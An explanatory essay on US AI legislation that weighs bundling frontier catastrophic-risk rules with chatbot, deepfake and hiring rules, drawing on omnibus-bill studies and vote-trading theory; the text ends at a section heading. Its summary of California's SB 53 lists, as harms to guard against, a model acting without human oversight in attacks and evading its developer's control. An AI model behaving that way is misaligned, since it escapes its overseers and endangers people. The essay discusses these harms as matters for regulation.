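# Bundling catastrophic-risk rules with other AI harms in legislation

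## What does it mean to bundle catastrophic-risk rules with other AI rules?

Bundling means combining measures on different subjects so that legislators accept or reject them together. In AI policy, a legislature can write a statute almost entirely about catastrophic risk, such as the danger that one of the most powerful AI models helps someone release a biological weapon or carries out a destructive cyberattack on its own. Or it can combine those rules with others on chatbots that talk to children, faked videos, software that screens job applicants, or layoffs. Bundling might help rules on an unfamiliar subject pass because they are joined to popular ones, but legislators might also bargain the unfamiliar rules away or reject the whole package.

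US state legislators now face this choice every session. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, an analysis by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025. They found narrow bills gaining on broad ones, with separate bills on chatbots, pricing algorithms, automated decisions and the most powerful models each appearing in at least a dozen states. California and New York enacted the first two statutes on catastrophic AI risk in 2025. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI law.

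### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and frontier rules

A frontier model is one of the largest general-purpose AI models, and the law identifies such models by the amount of computing used to train them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting both the first training run and later fine-tuning. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

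SB 53 also has a definition of catastrophic risk that several later bills follow closely. It starts from "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute to" a harm. The harm must then meet three conditions:

- It is large: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share price does not count.
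- It comes from a single incident.
- It happens by one of three routes. The model gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

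The legislature also excluded lawful activity of the federal government and information that a person could find in much the same form without a foundation model.

These conditions exclude most of what the public worries about. If a chatbot's conversations contributed to sixty suicides over a year, the deaths would exceed the threshold but would not come from a single incident, and encouraging self-harm is not among the three routes. A hiring program that turned away a million applicants because of their race would not qualify either. A deepfake fraud (one that uses a convincing AI-made imitation of a real person) would qualify only if a model ran it without meaningful supervision and one incident cost more than a billion dollars. The law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise contrasts SB 53's subject with "more immediate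 risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns."

Frontier rules are the duties legislatures place on developers to deal with catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only in-house. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against employees who disclose a catastrophic danger. Some other proposals add outside audits.

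Rules on other AI harms impose different duties. State laws on companion chatbots typically make providers watch for signs that a user is suicidal and remind users that they are talking to a machine. Laws on synthetic media make developers mark AI-generated images, audio and video so that others can detect them. Laws on hiring tools require employers to tell applicants that software is helping to judge them. The federal WARN Act of 1988 already requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and an AI version would also require them to disclose whether automation caused it.

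Catastrophic-risk rules apply to a handful of very rich companies and guard against an event that may never happen. Other AI rules can reach thousands of ordinary businesses and address harms that already have victims, some of whom testify at hearings. Bundling them in one bill combines their supporters, but also their opponents.

### Five ways to join them

The tightest form of bundling is a fused bill, in which one duty covers both kinds of harm. Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), came close. It required separate published plans for public safety and child protection, but applied one ban on misleading statements, one incident-reporting channel and one penalty clause to both. These shared provisions used the term "covered risk," which meant either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk.

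A package keeps the subjects in separate chapters, each with its own duties and often its own enforcer. DLA Piper's client alert *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes Connecticut's SB 5 as "a set of separate AI bills linked together." People call a large package an omnibus bill.

A rider is a measure that legislators attach to a bill on another subject because they expect that bill to pass. The two need very little connection. Members of Congress usually attach riders to the National Defense Authorization Act, which passes every year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that members of both parties were trying that month to attach limits on AI chip exports to the next act.

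In a vote trade, which political scientists call logrolling, each bill stays separate. Suppose one senator wants employers to report layoffs caused by AI, another wants outside audits of frontier models, and neither has a majority. If the first senator's allies vote for the audit bill on Tuesday and the second's allies vote for the layoff bill on Thursday, both bills pass, and neither text mentions the deal. But once the audit bill passes, the second senator's allies have what they wanted and could back out. The governor can also sign one bill and veto the other.

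Lastly, legislators can exchange frontier rules for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Developers accept national duties, and in return states lose the power to impose their own. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It came out of their broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Obernolte had tried for months to get a Democrat to sign on to a bill preempting state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. In explaining her support, Trahan gives more weight to the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with striking cyber abilities, so "exchange" describes the bill's text better than her motives.

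A measure can switch between bundled and standalone form before it passes. The FRONTIER Act was first part of a package and then its own bill, and in September Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. A standalone bill can also include other provisions. SB 53, the model standalone bill, also set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. "Standalone" here means that frontier rules are the main content.

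### Where a bill can die or shrink

Most bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is a little under 12 percent, for AI bills of every kind. (The much lower figure of 589 above comes from a different tracker, which shows how far such counts depend on what the counter includes.)

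A bill goes first to a committee, whose chair can decline to schedule it. A bundle is at a disadvantage because its subjects may belong to different committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into 11 bills. By mid-September, none had reached the floor.

Members can amend a bill on the floor, so a majority can remove an unpopular measure even from a bill that is sure to pass. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a federal budget bill, and the president signed the bill without it.

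The second chamber must then pass the same text, which gives a new set of committees and lobbyists a chance to block or weaken the bill. In the US Senate, ending debate on most legislation also takes 60 of 100 votes.

A president must sign or veto a bill as a whole, and most governors can strike out single items only in spending bills, so one objectionable chapter can lead to a veto of all the others. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a 2025 bill on children's chatbots, AB 1064, because he thought its prohibitions were broad enough to amount to a ban on children's use. If the bill had also contained frontier rules, the veto would have blocked them too. A governor can also use the threat of a veto to get a bill changed. New York's governor signed that state's frontier statute, the RAISE Act, on condition that legislators later amend it to match California's almost exactly.

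Companies, trade associations and the federal government can all still challenge a law in court after it is enacted. Three legal ideas determine how much bundling matters in those lawsuits.

Most state constitutions, but not the US Constitution, have a single-subject rule, which limits each bill to one subject. The rule is meant to stop legislators from winning a majority by combining unrelated measures that could not pass alone. Courts often interpret "subject" broadly, so a bill on "artificial intelligence" might well satisfy the rule, but a highway bill with frontier AI rules added probably would not.

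Severability is whether the rest of a statute stays in force when a court strikes down part of it. SB 53, like many statutes, has a clause providing that the rest does. A court will still ask whether the remaining provisions can work without the part it struck down, and separate chapters are easier to sever than parts of a single sentence that covers two harms.

Preemption comes in stronger and weaker versions. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan instead proposed floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whether states lose their stronger rules in an exchange depends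 on which version it uses.

### Four tests, and how they multiply

A bundle and a standalone bill can be compared on four criteria. The chance of enactment is how likely the frontier rules are to become law in any form. Strength is how much of the original duties they keep, including whether audits remain, who must comply, and how large the penalties are. Survival in court is the chance that no judge blocks them. Durability is how long they last before they expire or a legislature repeals or weakens them.

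Colorado's 2024 AI Act shows why the last two need separate entries. The act, a broad law on automated decisions, drew lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and from the US Justice Department. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement. The original was due to take effect on June 30, so it never applied to anyone.

A rule has to pass every test to do any good, so we multiply the scores. The numbers below are invented. Strength is the share of the duties in an ideal draft that the rules include, and durability is the share of the next ten years that the rules stay in force.

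| Test | Standalone bill | Bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of enactment | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Strength kept | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Survival in court | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Durability | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.108 | 0.096 |

The bundle is twice as likely to pass as the standalone bill, but its product is still about a tenth lower. It would need a 45 percent chance of enactment to draw level. Doing a little over a fifth worse than the standalone bill on each of the last three tests is enough to cancel the benefit of being twice as likely to pass. But the result is sensitive to the chances of enactment in the first row. If the standalone bill had only a 5 percent chance, its product would drop to 0.027 and the bundle would come out well ahead.

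Each figure has to be estimated assuming the rule has succeeded on the earlier tests, because the scores affect one another. For example, a weak rule is easier to pass and less likely to be challenged in court.

Legislators can also try again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the sponsor of Utah's HB 286 plans to reintroduce his proposal after withdrawing it in 2026. If the odds stay the same over three sessions, the standalone bill in the table has a 49 percent chance of passing at least once and the bundle has a 78 percent chance, so the bundle goes from twice as likely to pass to about 1.6 times as likely. That helps the standalone bill, provided its supporters can accept the delay and the odds do not worsen after a defeat.

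When a bill trades federal rules for preemption of state rules, the calculation also has to subtract the value of the state rules it displaces. If existing state rules are worth 0.30 on this scale and a federal statute worth 0.40 displaces them, the country gains 0.10. If the Senate weakens the statute to 0.25, enacting it leaves people less protected than if it had failed.

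## Do bundled bills become law more often than standalone bills?

In Congress, bundled bills become law much more often than standalone bills. Between 1979 and 1994, 98 percent of the bills that leaders folded into a larger package became law, compared with 28 percent of the bills that proceeded alone. Researchers who trace the text of bills find that about half of those that become law now do so as part of another bill. But leaders chose which bills to package, so these figures don't show how bundling would affect a particular bill's chances.

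### Counting the riders

The 98 and 28 percent figures come from Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001), a book-length study of omnibus bills in Congress. The congressional scholar Barbara Sinclair had noted that there was "no technical definition" of an omnibus bill, so Krutz wrote his own. He started with 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994, mostly the ones that got the most space in Congressional Quarterly's yearbook. He called a bill omnibus if it covered at least three of 19 policy areas (or ten of 224 narrower topics) and was more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. Of the 242 bills that qualified, over 98 percent became law, so fewer than five failed.

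He then took 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994 and read the yearbook to see which ones leaders had attached to an omnibus bill. Leaders had attached 511, or 16 percent. If 98 percent of those and 28 percent of the others became law, the attached bills made up about 500 of the 1,250 bills that became law, or 40 percent.

In *More Effective Than We Thought*, a 2020 article in the American Journal of Political Science, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson used text-matching software, of the kind that detects plagiarism, to find complete bills that had become law as insertions in other bills over two decades. They estimate in their LegBranch summary, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, that these "hitchhikers" make up about half of all bills that become law. That is probably an undercount, because they looked only for whole bills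 that were inserted within a single two-year Congress. They didn't count a bill introduced in 2013 and inserted into a 2016 law, or a bill that contributed only some of its sections. The Center for Effective Lawmaking describes a newer study of 30 years of laws, which finds that more bills now become law embedded in other measures than on their own.

The share of laws that started as riders is not the same as a rider's chance of becoming law. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and about 300 become law. If counting bills enacted inside other bills roughly doubles that number, a bill picked at random has roughly a 3 percent chance of passing alone and a 3 percent chance of passing inside another bill. A sponsor wants to know her chance of success if she tries to get her bill into a package, but Congress doesn't record those attempts.

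### Which bills leaders pick

Most packages have what Krutz, following Sinclair, calls a nucleus, a core that has wide support or that Congress has to pass, such as a spending bill. Members argue about the nucleus and pay little attention to the rest. Leaders can also skip steps that kill ordinary bills. Sinclair showed that the Senate skipped committee consideration entirely for a large drug bill in 1988. A political scientist writing on the London School of Economics' blog site (LSE, 2014) studied nearly four decades of Senate spending bills and found that the majority party combined them partly to shield itself from damaging votes. The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* calls an omnibus bill near the end of a session "the last train to leave the station", and party leaders come under pressure to add one more item.

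The federal airport development program is a typical example of a measure added to a larger bill. Its authority expired in 1980, and several attempts to renew it failed because members disagreed about its direction and nine committees in the two chambers had a say. In 1982 Senate leaders attached it to a popular tax bill. The chairman of the House aviation subcommittee was content with this, saying, "We would otherwise have had contentious amendments offered."

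Krutz used a logistic regression to find what set the 511 attached bills apart. The method estimates how much each trait of a bill changes the odds that leaders attach it, holding the other traits fixed. The odds were higher for bills that faced opposition in Congress or from the president, were on the majority party's agenda, had a majority-party sponsor, included local spending, or covered a subject split among many committees. They were much lower for bills with heavy press coverage.

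Krutz reports these effects for a bill that starts with an even chance of attachment, where they are largest. Most bills start much lower, so the table applies his estimates to a bill that starts at the 16 percent average.

| Kind of bill | Approximate chance of attachment |
|---|---|
| Average bill | 16% |
| Opposed by the president | 61% |
| Opposed within Congress | 43% |
| Covered much more heavily than average (one standard deviation) | 1% |
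| Opposed within Congress and heavily covered | 5% |
| Opposed within Congress, heavily covered, and split among unusually many committees | 23% |

These are rough conversions of estimates from 30 to 45 years ago, but the pattern is relevant to AI. Frontier rules have opponents and fall under many committees, which should make packaging attractive to leaders. If the rules are also famous, packaging loses most of its advantage. Krutz's explanation is that members want a say on big policy changes and presidents want to be able to veto them separately, so leaders who abused packaging would face a revolt.

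This pattern may come from how Krutz measured prominence, which was by the number of lines the yearbook gave each bill. Once leaders had attached a bill to a package, the editors may have covered it under the package, making it look obscure only because it was attached. The effect is probably real, given how members talk about omnibus bills, but I wouldn't rely on its exact size.

Krutz found that majority members had the advantage in getting their bills attached to others. Casas Salleras and colleagues found that sponsors of successful hitchhikers were much more likely to be rank-and-file or minority members than sponsors of successful standalone bills, and that counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members with at least one success. Both findings can be true because the majority does better on both routes, but its lead is smaller among hitchhikers. Senators gain the most from hitchhiking,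 since the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. More Senate bills become law as hitchhikers on House bills than on their own.

A party's proposals can become law as part of a package that the whole party votes against. No Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but when the same team compared it with bills that had failed in that Congress, they found that it contained many provisions Republicans had first proposed.

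### Why 98 against 28 misleads

The biggest problem is that nobody knows how the attached bills would have done alone. If they were like the other bills, about 143 of the 511 would have passed anyway, and packaging produced about 358 additional laws. If leaders attached only bills that were going to pass in any case, packaging produced no additional laws.

Krutz's results suggest that the raw gap could overstate or understate the benefit of bundling. About a tenth of the attached bills were regular appropriations bills, which Congress has to pass in some form every year, and majority-party priorities would have done better than average on their own. But leaders also favored bills with opponents, and many of those would have done worse than 28 percent, so the raw gap may understate the benefit for them.

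Timing also makes packages look more successful. Party leaders assembled the 1988 trade act, for example, between the committee stage and the floor. A bill that had died in committee months earlier had little chance of getting into a package, but it still counts as a failed standalone bill. Krutz reduced this problem by leaving out the thousands of bills that nobody pushed, but he couldn't eliminate it.

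Studies can also miss failed packages. Krutz looked for omnibus bills among those with the most coverage, and a package that its authors abandon early may never get much. A study like this could easily miss the Great American AI Act, which its authors split up. Large packages can also fail late, though. MinnPost's *Why the Minnesota Legislature loves hates massive omnibus bills* (2019) describes a 2018 package, known as "Omnibus Prime", that the state's governor vetoed.

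The attached bills in Krutz's data became law at the same 98 percent rate as the packages, which suggests that his count of attached bills includes few measures that leaders added and later removed. The moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from the 2025 budget bill, is a recent example of such a measure. If Krutz's data count 100 of these measures as unattached, reclassifying them as attached would cut the success rate for riders from 98 to 82 percent. Reclassifying 300 would cut it to 62 percent.

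A measure can also become law after losing most of its content. *Tricameral Legislating* (Grossman 2006) describes how conference committees, the joint panels that reconcile House and Senate versions of a bill, increasingly removed provisions that both chambers had passed and added ones that neither had. Congress almost always approved the result. Krutz recorded whether leaders attached a bill, but not how much of it was left. A safety bill that lost its audits and penalties but kept its reporting duty would still count as a success. Of the four tests, the 98 percent figure therefore covers enactment at best, and strength has to be measured separately.

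Krutz avoided some of this problem by comparing the 23 Congresses from 1949 to 1994 instead of individual bills. After controlling for divided government, the budget deficit and the start of a president's term, he found that Congresses that relied more on omnibus bills passed more important laws and a larger share of the important proposals before them. If leaders were only repackaging bills that would have passed anyway, there should be no such link. But 23 data points are very few for a model with four or five variables. His list of important laws, which he took from another scholar, also included some omnibus bills and at least one measure from inside a budget package, so part of the link comes from which laws he counted.

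### What a fair test would look like

The ideal experiment would use 200 proposals whose sponsors would accept either a package or a standalone bill. For each one, the leadership would flip a coin to decide whether it goes into the next suitable package or to the floor as its own bill. Proposals that leaders drop from a package would stay in the packaged group. Five years after the coin flip, researchers would measure what share of each proposal's original duties is in force, scoring a failed proposal as zero. The difference between the two groups' averages would be the effect of packaging, including any weakening of the proposals.

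Legislative leaders won't choose at random which provisions to bundle, but a researcher could partly make up for this by following provisions instead of bills. Text matching would find every draft of every package, including those that failed. The researcher could then compare each provision that entered a package at a given stage with a similar one left out for a reason unrelated to its merits, such as a committee's jurisdiction. The weakness of this method is the assumption that merits played no part, since leaders usually have reasons for leaving a provision out.

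Better evidence would come from a change in the law that made bundling harder for everyone at once, and state constitutions seem to offer one.

### Single-subject rules as a test

Gilbert's 2006 law review article *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* counted 43 states with some version of the single-subject rule. In Arkansas and Mississippi, the rule applies only to spending bills. If bundling helps bills pass, legislatures in those 43 states should enact fewer proposals than those in the other seven, other things being equal.

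The seven states without the rule are North Carolina and the six New England states, including Connecticut, the home of SB 5. Comparing them with the other 43 therefore mostly compares New England with the rest of the country, and the two differ in many other ways. A researcher also can't compare the same state before and after it adopted the rule, because 39 of the 43 adopted it before 1910 and the last four adopted it when they became states.

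The rule is also weaker in practice than its wording suggests. Gilbert found 8,787 cases since 1844 that mention it, over a thousand of them between 2000 and 2005, but that count includes cases about ballot measures and cases where the rule was a side issue. When he read every case from three states, he found that challengers had won 22 percent of the time in Nevada, 14 percent in South Carolina and 7 percent in Utah. Briffault's *The Single Subject Rule* similarly concludes that courts nationwide have read "subject" generously and rejected most challenges to legislation, though they have found violations more often in recent decades.

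Courts have lately been tougher on laws that citizens propose and vote on directly. Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, describes strict and notoriously inconsistent enforcement of the rule against these measures. Gilbert, in *Does Law Matter?*, used surveys to measure how many subjects each ballot proposition in a set contained. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the most subjects than in the one with the fewest, so the text matters a good deal. But the judges' ideology also predicted their votes, especially on high-profile measures. If the same holds for ordinary bills, which he didn't test, a bundle on a politically heated subject such as AI would be at more risk than the low rates in those three states imply.

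There is little direct evidence on whether single-subject rules affect how much legislation passes. Minnesota's experience suggests that such a rule does little by itself to stop bundling. The state's constitution has a single-subject clause, but its legislature is known for enormous omnibus bills. State senator John Marty told MinnPost that the number of bills passed had fallen to about a quarter of what it was four decades earlier, with no drop in the amount of legislating. Counting enacted bills is therefore a poor way to measure how much legislation passes. If a court forced Minnesota to split its packages, the count would jump even if the same provisions became law.

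A single-subject rule could also shift power toward the executive. Krutz gives the example of a president who likes eight of ten bills and dislikes two. If the bills arrive separately, he signs eight and vetoes two, but if they arrive as one package, he has to accept the two to get the eight. Brown (2012), in *Item Veto's Sting*, modeled this bargaining and found that executives with a single-subject rule or an item veto can be far more powerful than those without. A working rule should therefore hurt measures the governor dislikes and make little difference to those the governor wants. This prediction comes from theory and simulations, and it depends on the rule being enforced.

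The evidence on spending is weaker still. Endersby and Towle, in *Effects of Constitutional and Political Controls on State Expenditures*, found that legal restrictions on state appropriations were ineffective or counterproductive, while control of the legislature by a single party was associated with lower spending. They studied these restrictions as a group, so their result is only indirect evidence about single-subject rules. Any effect of single-subject rules on spending is also likely to be small, because Illinois exempts spending bills from its rule and courts in several other states apply their rules more leniently to such bills.

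The most promising test would use changes in how strictly courts enforce the single-subject rule. Gilbert cites work from 2001 that describes relatively strict rulings against legislatures in Illinois, Minnesota and Missouri. A researcher could take every provision introduced in those states in the ten years before and after courts became stricter, calculate the share that became law in any form, and compare the trend with states whose courts stayed lenient. The comparison would be imperfect, since judges may become stricter because a legislature has started to bundle more, and the strictness may not last. By 2019 Minnesota's supreme court was again reluctant to enforce the rule. Still, this would be better evidence on the effect of bundling than any drawn from the rule so far.

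### What this means for a new duty on AI developers

The case for bundling is strongest for a reauthorization, a bill that renews an existing program before or after its legal authority expires. The airport program had beneficiaries in many districts, and people disagreed about its direction. Attaching it to the tax bill got it past nine committees and a messy floor debate. Small technical bills are also good candidates. Casas Salleras and colleagues suspect that hitchhiker bills are more likely to be judged on their merits than on their partisan implications because so few people notice them.

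Frontier developers would soon notice rules for them in a bundled bill, because they can afford to have lawyers read every draft. They could then ask a friendly member to strike or soften the provision. Congress has used bundled bills to impose new duties on business, as when a 1986 budget act made employers offer departing workers continued health coverage. But Krutz thought leaders would never bundle something the size of President Clinton's health plan, because members "would go ballistic". A reporting duty for frontier developers is closer in size to the 1986 provision, while a licensing system with a new federal agency would be closer to the Clinton plan.

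It also matters what the rules are bundled with. Krutz's 98 percent figure describes packages that leaders built to succeed, usually around a must-pass measure. A bill that combines frontier rules with rules on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software has no such measure at its core, unless one of its chapters is popular enough to fill that role. It is still a bundle as defined here, but it has more in common with the packages that drop out of the data.

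So a sponsor whose party leaders have promised her a place in the annual defense bill can reasonably assume much better odds than her bill would have alone. The odds would still be well short of 98 percent, because a contested rider can be removed on the floor or in the final negotiations. The sponsor of a broad AI bill doesn't have that advantage. These studies give her no reason to assume that adding chapters multiplies her bill's chance of passage, and she would do better to count the votes that each chapter gains and loses.

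## How does vote trading work, and could it carry frontier rules?

Vote trading can pass two bills that would each fail alone, provided each side needs the other's votes. Supporters of frontier rules could gain by trading with a group whose own bill is a few votes short of a majority. They gain much less by adding the rules to a bill that would pass anyway, such as a typical bill on children's chatbots, because legislators who want only the popular part can remove the rest.

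### Two bills and three legislators

Suppose three legislators, A, B and C, are considering bill X, on child safety, and bill Y, which contains frontier rules. Each number is what a legislator gains or loses if a bill becomes law. A bill that fails is worth zero to everyone, and each legislator votes for anything that leaves her better off.

| Legislator | X | Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | -1 | +2 |
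| B | -1 | +3 | +2 |
| C | -3 | -3 | -6 |
| Total | -1 | -1 | -2 |

If the bills are voted on separately, B and C defeat X, and A and C defeat Y. If a leader combines them in one package, A and B each gain 2 and the package passes 2 to 1. C loses 6, so the group ends up 2 worse off than if nothing had passed. Trades can also raise the total. If C lost only 1 on each bill, the package would leave the group 2 better off, and the vote would still be 2 to 1, because the size of C's loss doesn't affect the count.

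A would prefer X alone, since it is worth 3 to her and the package is worth 2. But if she helps C strike Y, B has no reason left to vote for X and X fails, so A will defend Y if she thinks one step ahead.

Now suppose X is popular.

| Legislator | X | Y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | -1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| C | +2 | -3 | -1 |
| Total | +6 | -1 | +5 |

X passes 3 to 0 on its own, and Y fails 2 to 1. The package would pass 2 to 1 if the only alternative were passing neither. But if anyone offers an amendment to strike Y, A votes for it to get 3 instead of 2, and C votes for it to get 2 instead of losing 1. X then passes unanimously without Y. B can't prevent this by threatening to vote against X, because A and C can pass it without her. Y survives only if something blocks the amendment, such as a rule against floor amendments. With that protection, leaders could make Y much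 stronger, since A would accept a Y that lowered her payoff by almost 3.

State legislators have been passing chatbot bills by near-unanimous votes, so the second example is closer to the AI case. But sponsors had already written those bills, and often softened them, to win support. A bill that let parents sue or barred minors from some chatbots would have more opponents. Its sponsors might be a few votes short, and frontier supporters could then offer those votes in return for help with Y. Child-safety groups may therefore have a reason to trade for stronger rules, even when they could pass a weaker bill without trading.

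### Who pays for a trade

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for vote trading in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Their chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, available online at Econlib, argues that majority voting is flawed because it counts a passionate opponent and a barely interested supporter equally. If the two can trade votes, each gives up something minor for something important, and both are better off. Trading changes the result only when the minority cares much more than the majority.

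That condition holds on both sides of the argument over frontier rules. Some supporters care about little else, while most legislators have mild views. But the few companies the rules would cover also care intensely, and their allies in the legislature can trade votes too. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. A majority with mild preferences might approve it in a national referendum, but Congress never would, because the threatened minority would trade its votes on other bills to stop it. A frontier rule with lukewarm majority support could fail the same way.

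Their main example is a township of 100 farmers, where four or five depend on each stretch of local road and everyone shares the repair bill. If they vote road by road, nobody's road gets repaired, so they trade votes. Each farmer needs only 51 votes, so he considers only the cost of the roads in his own bargain. But his neighbors strike overlapping bargains, and he also pays for the roads in those.

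Suppose 20 roads each serve five farmers. Repairing a road costs all 100 farmers $10 each and is worth $150 to each of the five who use it. A farmer who joins a deal to repair 11 roads expects to pay $110 for a benefit of $150. Once overlapping deals have repaired all 20 roads, he has paid $200 and is $50 worse off. Refusing to trade would leave him even worse off, because he would pay for everyone else's road and his own would go unrepaired.

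William Riker and Steven Brams showed in "The Paradox of Vote Trading" (1973) that vote trading can leave every voter worse off even when each trade helps both traders. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, retrace their example, which has three voters and six proposals. Without trading, all six pass and each voter ends up with a payoff of 2. Each pair of voters then makes one trade that defeats two proposals, which raises both partners' payoffs by 2 and lowers the third voter's by 6. Every voter takes part in two trades and is hurt by the third, so each gains 4, loses 6 and finishes at 0.

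The paradox matters for AI because other groups trade votes too. If supporters of frontier rules help pass an employment bill, and that bill's sponsors then help someone else pass a broad exemption for AI developers, the supporters of frontier rules may end up worse off.

Bundling can also defeat proposals that majorities favor, a point Casella and Macé credit to Joseph Kadane. For example, three bills might each be worth +1 to two legislators and -3 to the third, with a different legislator losing each time. Voted on separately, every bill passes 2 to 1. In a single package, each legislator gains 2 and loses 3, so all three vote no. AI bills could follow this pattern if employers object to layoff notices, chatbot companies to child-safety duties and frontier developers to audits. A package would face opposition from all three groups at once, even if each bill might have passed separately.

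The number of chapters therefore matters as much as whether to bundle. Casella and Macé give an example from the economists Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which each of three voters gains 3 from her own proposal and loses 2 from each of the others. Alone, every proposal fails. A package of two passes because each of its two beneficiaries gains 1 overall. If the third is added, every voter loses 1 overall and the package fails unanimously.

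### Why deals come apart

The first package above is unstable. A and B prefer it to nothing, but A and C prefer X alone to the package, and B and C prefer nothing to X alone. Every outcome loses a majority vote to some other outcome, so some majority always has a reason to reopen the deal.

The economist Peter Bernholz showed in 1973 and 1974 that such cycles occur whenever a majority prefers a package to the result of separate votes, assuming nobody's view of one bill depends on what happens to the other. Under that assumption, separate votes give the majority's choice on each bill. Any other combination would lose to the same combination with one bill switched to the side the majority prefers, so only the result of separate votes could beat every alternative. If a majority prefers a package to that result, no combination beats all the others.

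Schwartz (1977), in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading*, reaches the same conclusion about separate votes and adds that trading can lead away from an outcome that no winning coalition wants to replace. He also argues that trading doesn't always imply a cycle. Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, reconciles the claims by distinguishing two kinds of deal. A deal that benefits a majority implies a cycle. But there may be no cycle when two or three legislators trade at the expense of a majority that could reverse the deal but doesn't organize to do so.

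In the second example, X alone beats every other combination, including any with Y in it. B can only hope that the others don't get to vote on removing Y.

The assumption that views on the two bills are independent may not hold for fused bills. Suppose A and B each think a reporting office for AI incidents would cost 2, and that reports on chatbots and reports on frontier models would each be worth 1.5. To them, an office with only one of these duties would be worth -0.5, but an office with both would be worth +1. The combined bill passes over C's objection, and neither A nor B has any reason to strip out half of it. A fused bill is more stable than a package if its two halves share costs in this way, but if sponsors only put two unrelated duties in the same sentence, the incentive to separate them remains.

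In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2019) study trading over several rounds, treating votes as objects that change hands for good. They prove that some finite sequence of trades always leads to an allocation that nobody can profitably trade away from. Casella and Macé explain that trades between pairs always come to an end because each trader gives up a vote on something she cares about less for one on something she cares about more, which can't go on forever. But the result can still leave everyone worse off than without trading, as it did for Riker and Brams's voters.

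In the first example, A would give B her vote on Y in exchange for B's vote on X. A would then control two of the three votes on X and B two of the three on Y, so C couldn't change either outcome and the deal would hold despite the cycle. But real legislators can only promise their votes, not hand them over.

Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, explain why promises to trade votes are hard to rely on. By the time the second bill comes up, public opinion may have shifted or someone may have amended the bill, and only the partner who still owes a vote knows whether that is the real reason for backing out. An omnibus bill limits this problem by putting everything to a single vote. Casella and Macé describe laboratory experiments consistent with this account, in which participants who voted on issues in sequence approved the early ones more often than the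 later ones. So if supporters of frontier rules have to trade across separate bills, they should try to have theirs come up first.

The other problem arises after both bills have passed. Weingast and Marshall imagine legislators who want dams trading votes with legislators who want a regulatory agency. Once the dams are built, the first group can vote to abolish the agency. Frontier rules have the same weakness, because their value depends on years of funding, enforcement and updated thresholds. Partners who want a one-time grant can turn against the rules as soon as the money arrives, while partners who need the same office to keep enforcing their own rules have more reason to keep supporting them.

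Weingast and Marshall argue that the committee system protects vote trades, because a committee that decides which bills on its subject reach the floor can block a repeal that a majority would support. They also argue that trades within one committee are more likely to succeed, since the committee can send the floor a single bill. A trade between chatbot rules and frontier-model rules would have this advantage in a state where one technology committee handles both, but not in Congress, where the Great American AI Act faced as many as eight House committees.

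Committee protection has limits. Weingast and Marshall assumed that parties put no constraints on their members, which was more realistic in 1988 than it is now. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1986) had already argued that a committee's power to block and propose bills does not fully explain its influence, since a majority can rewrite a proposal on the floor. If a committee later sends up a bill to fix the chatbot chapter of an AI law, other members could amend it to weaken the frontier chapter.

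### Do legislators really trade?

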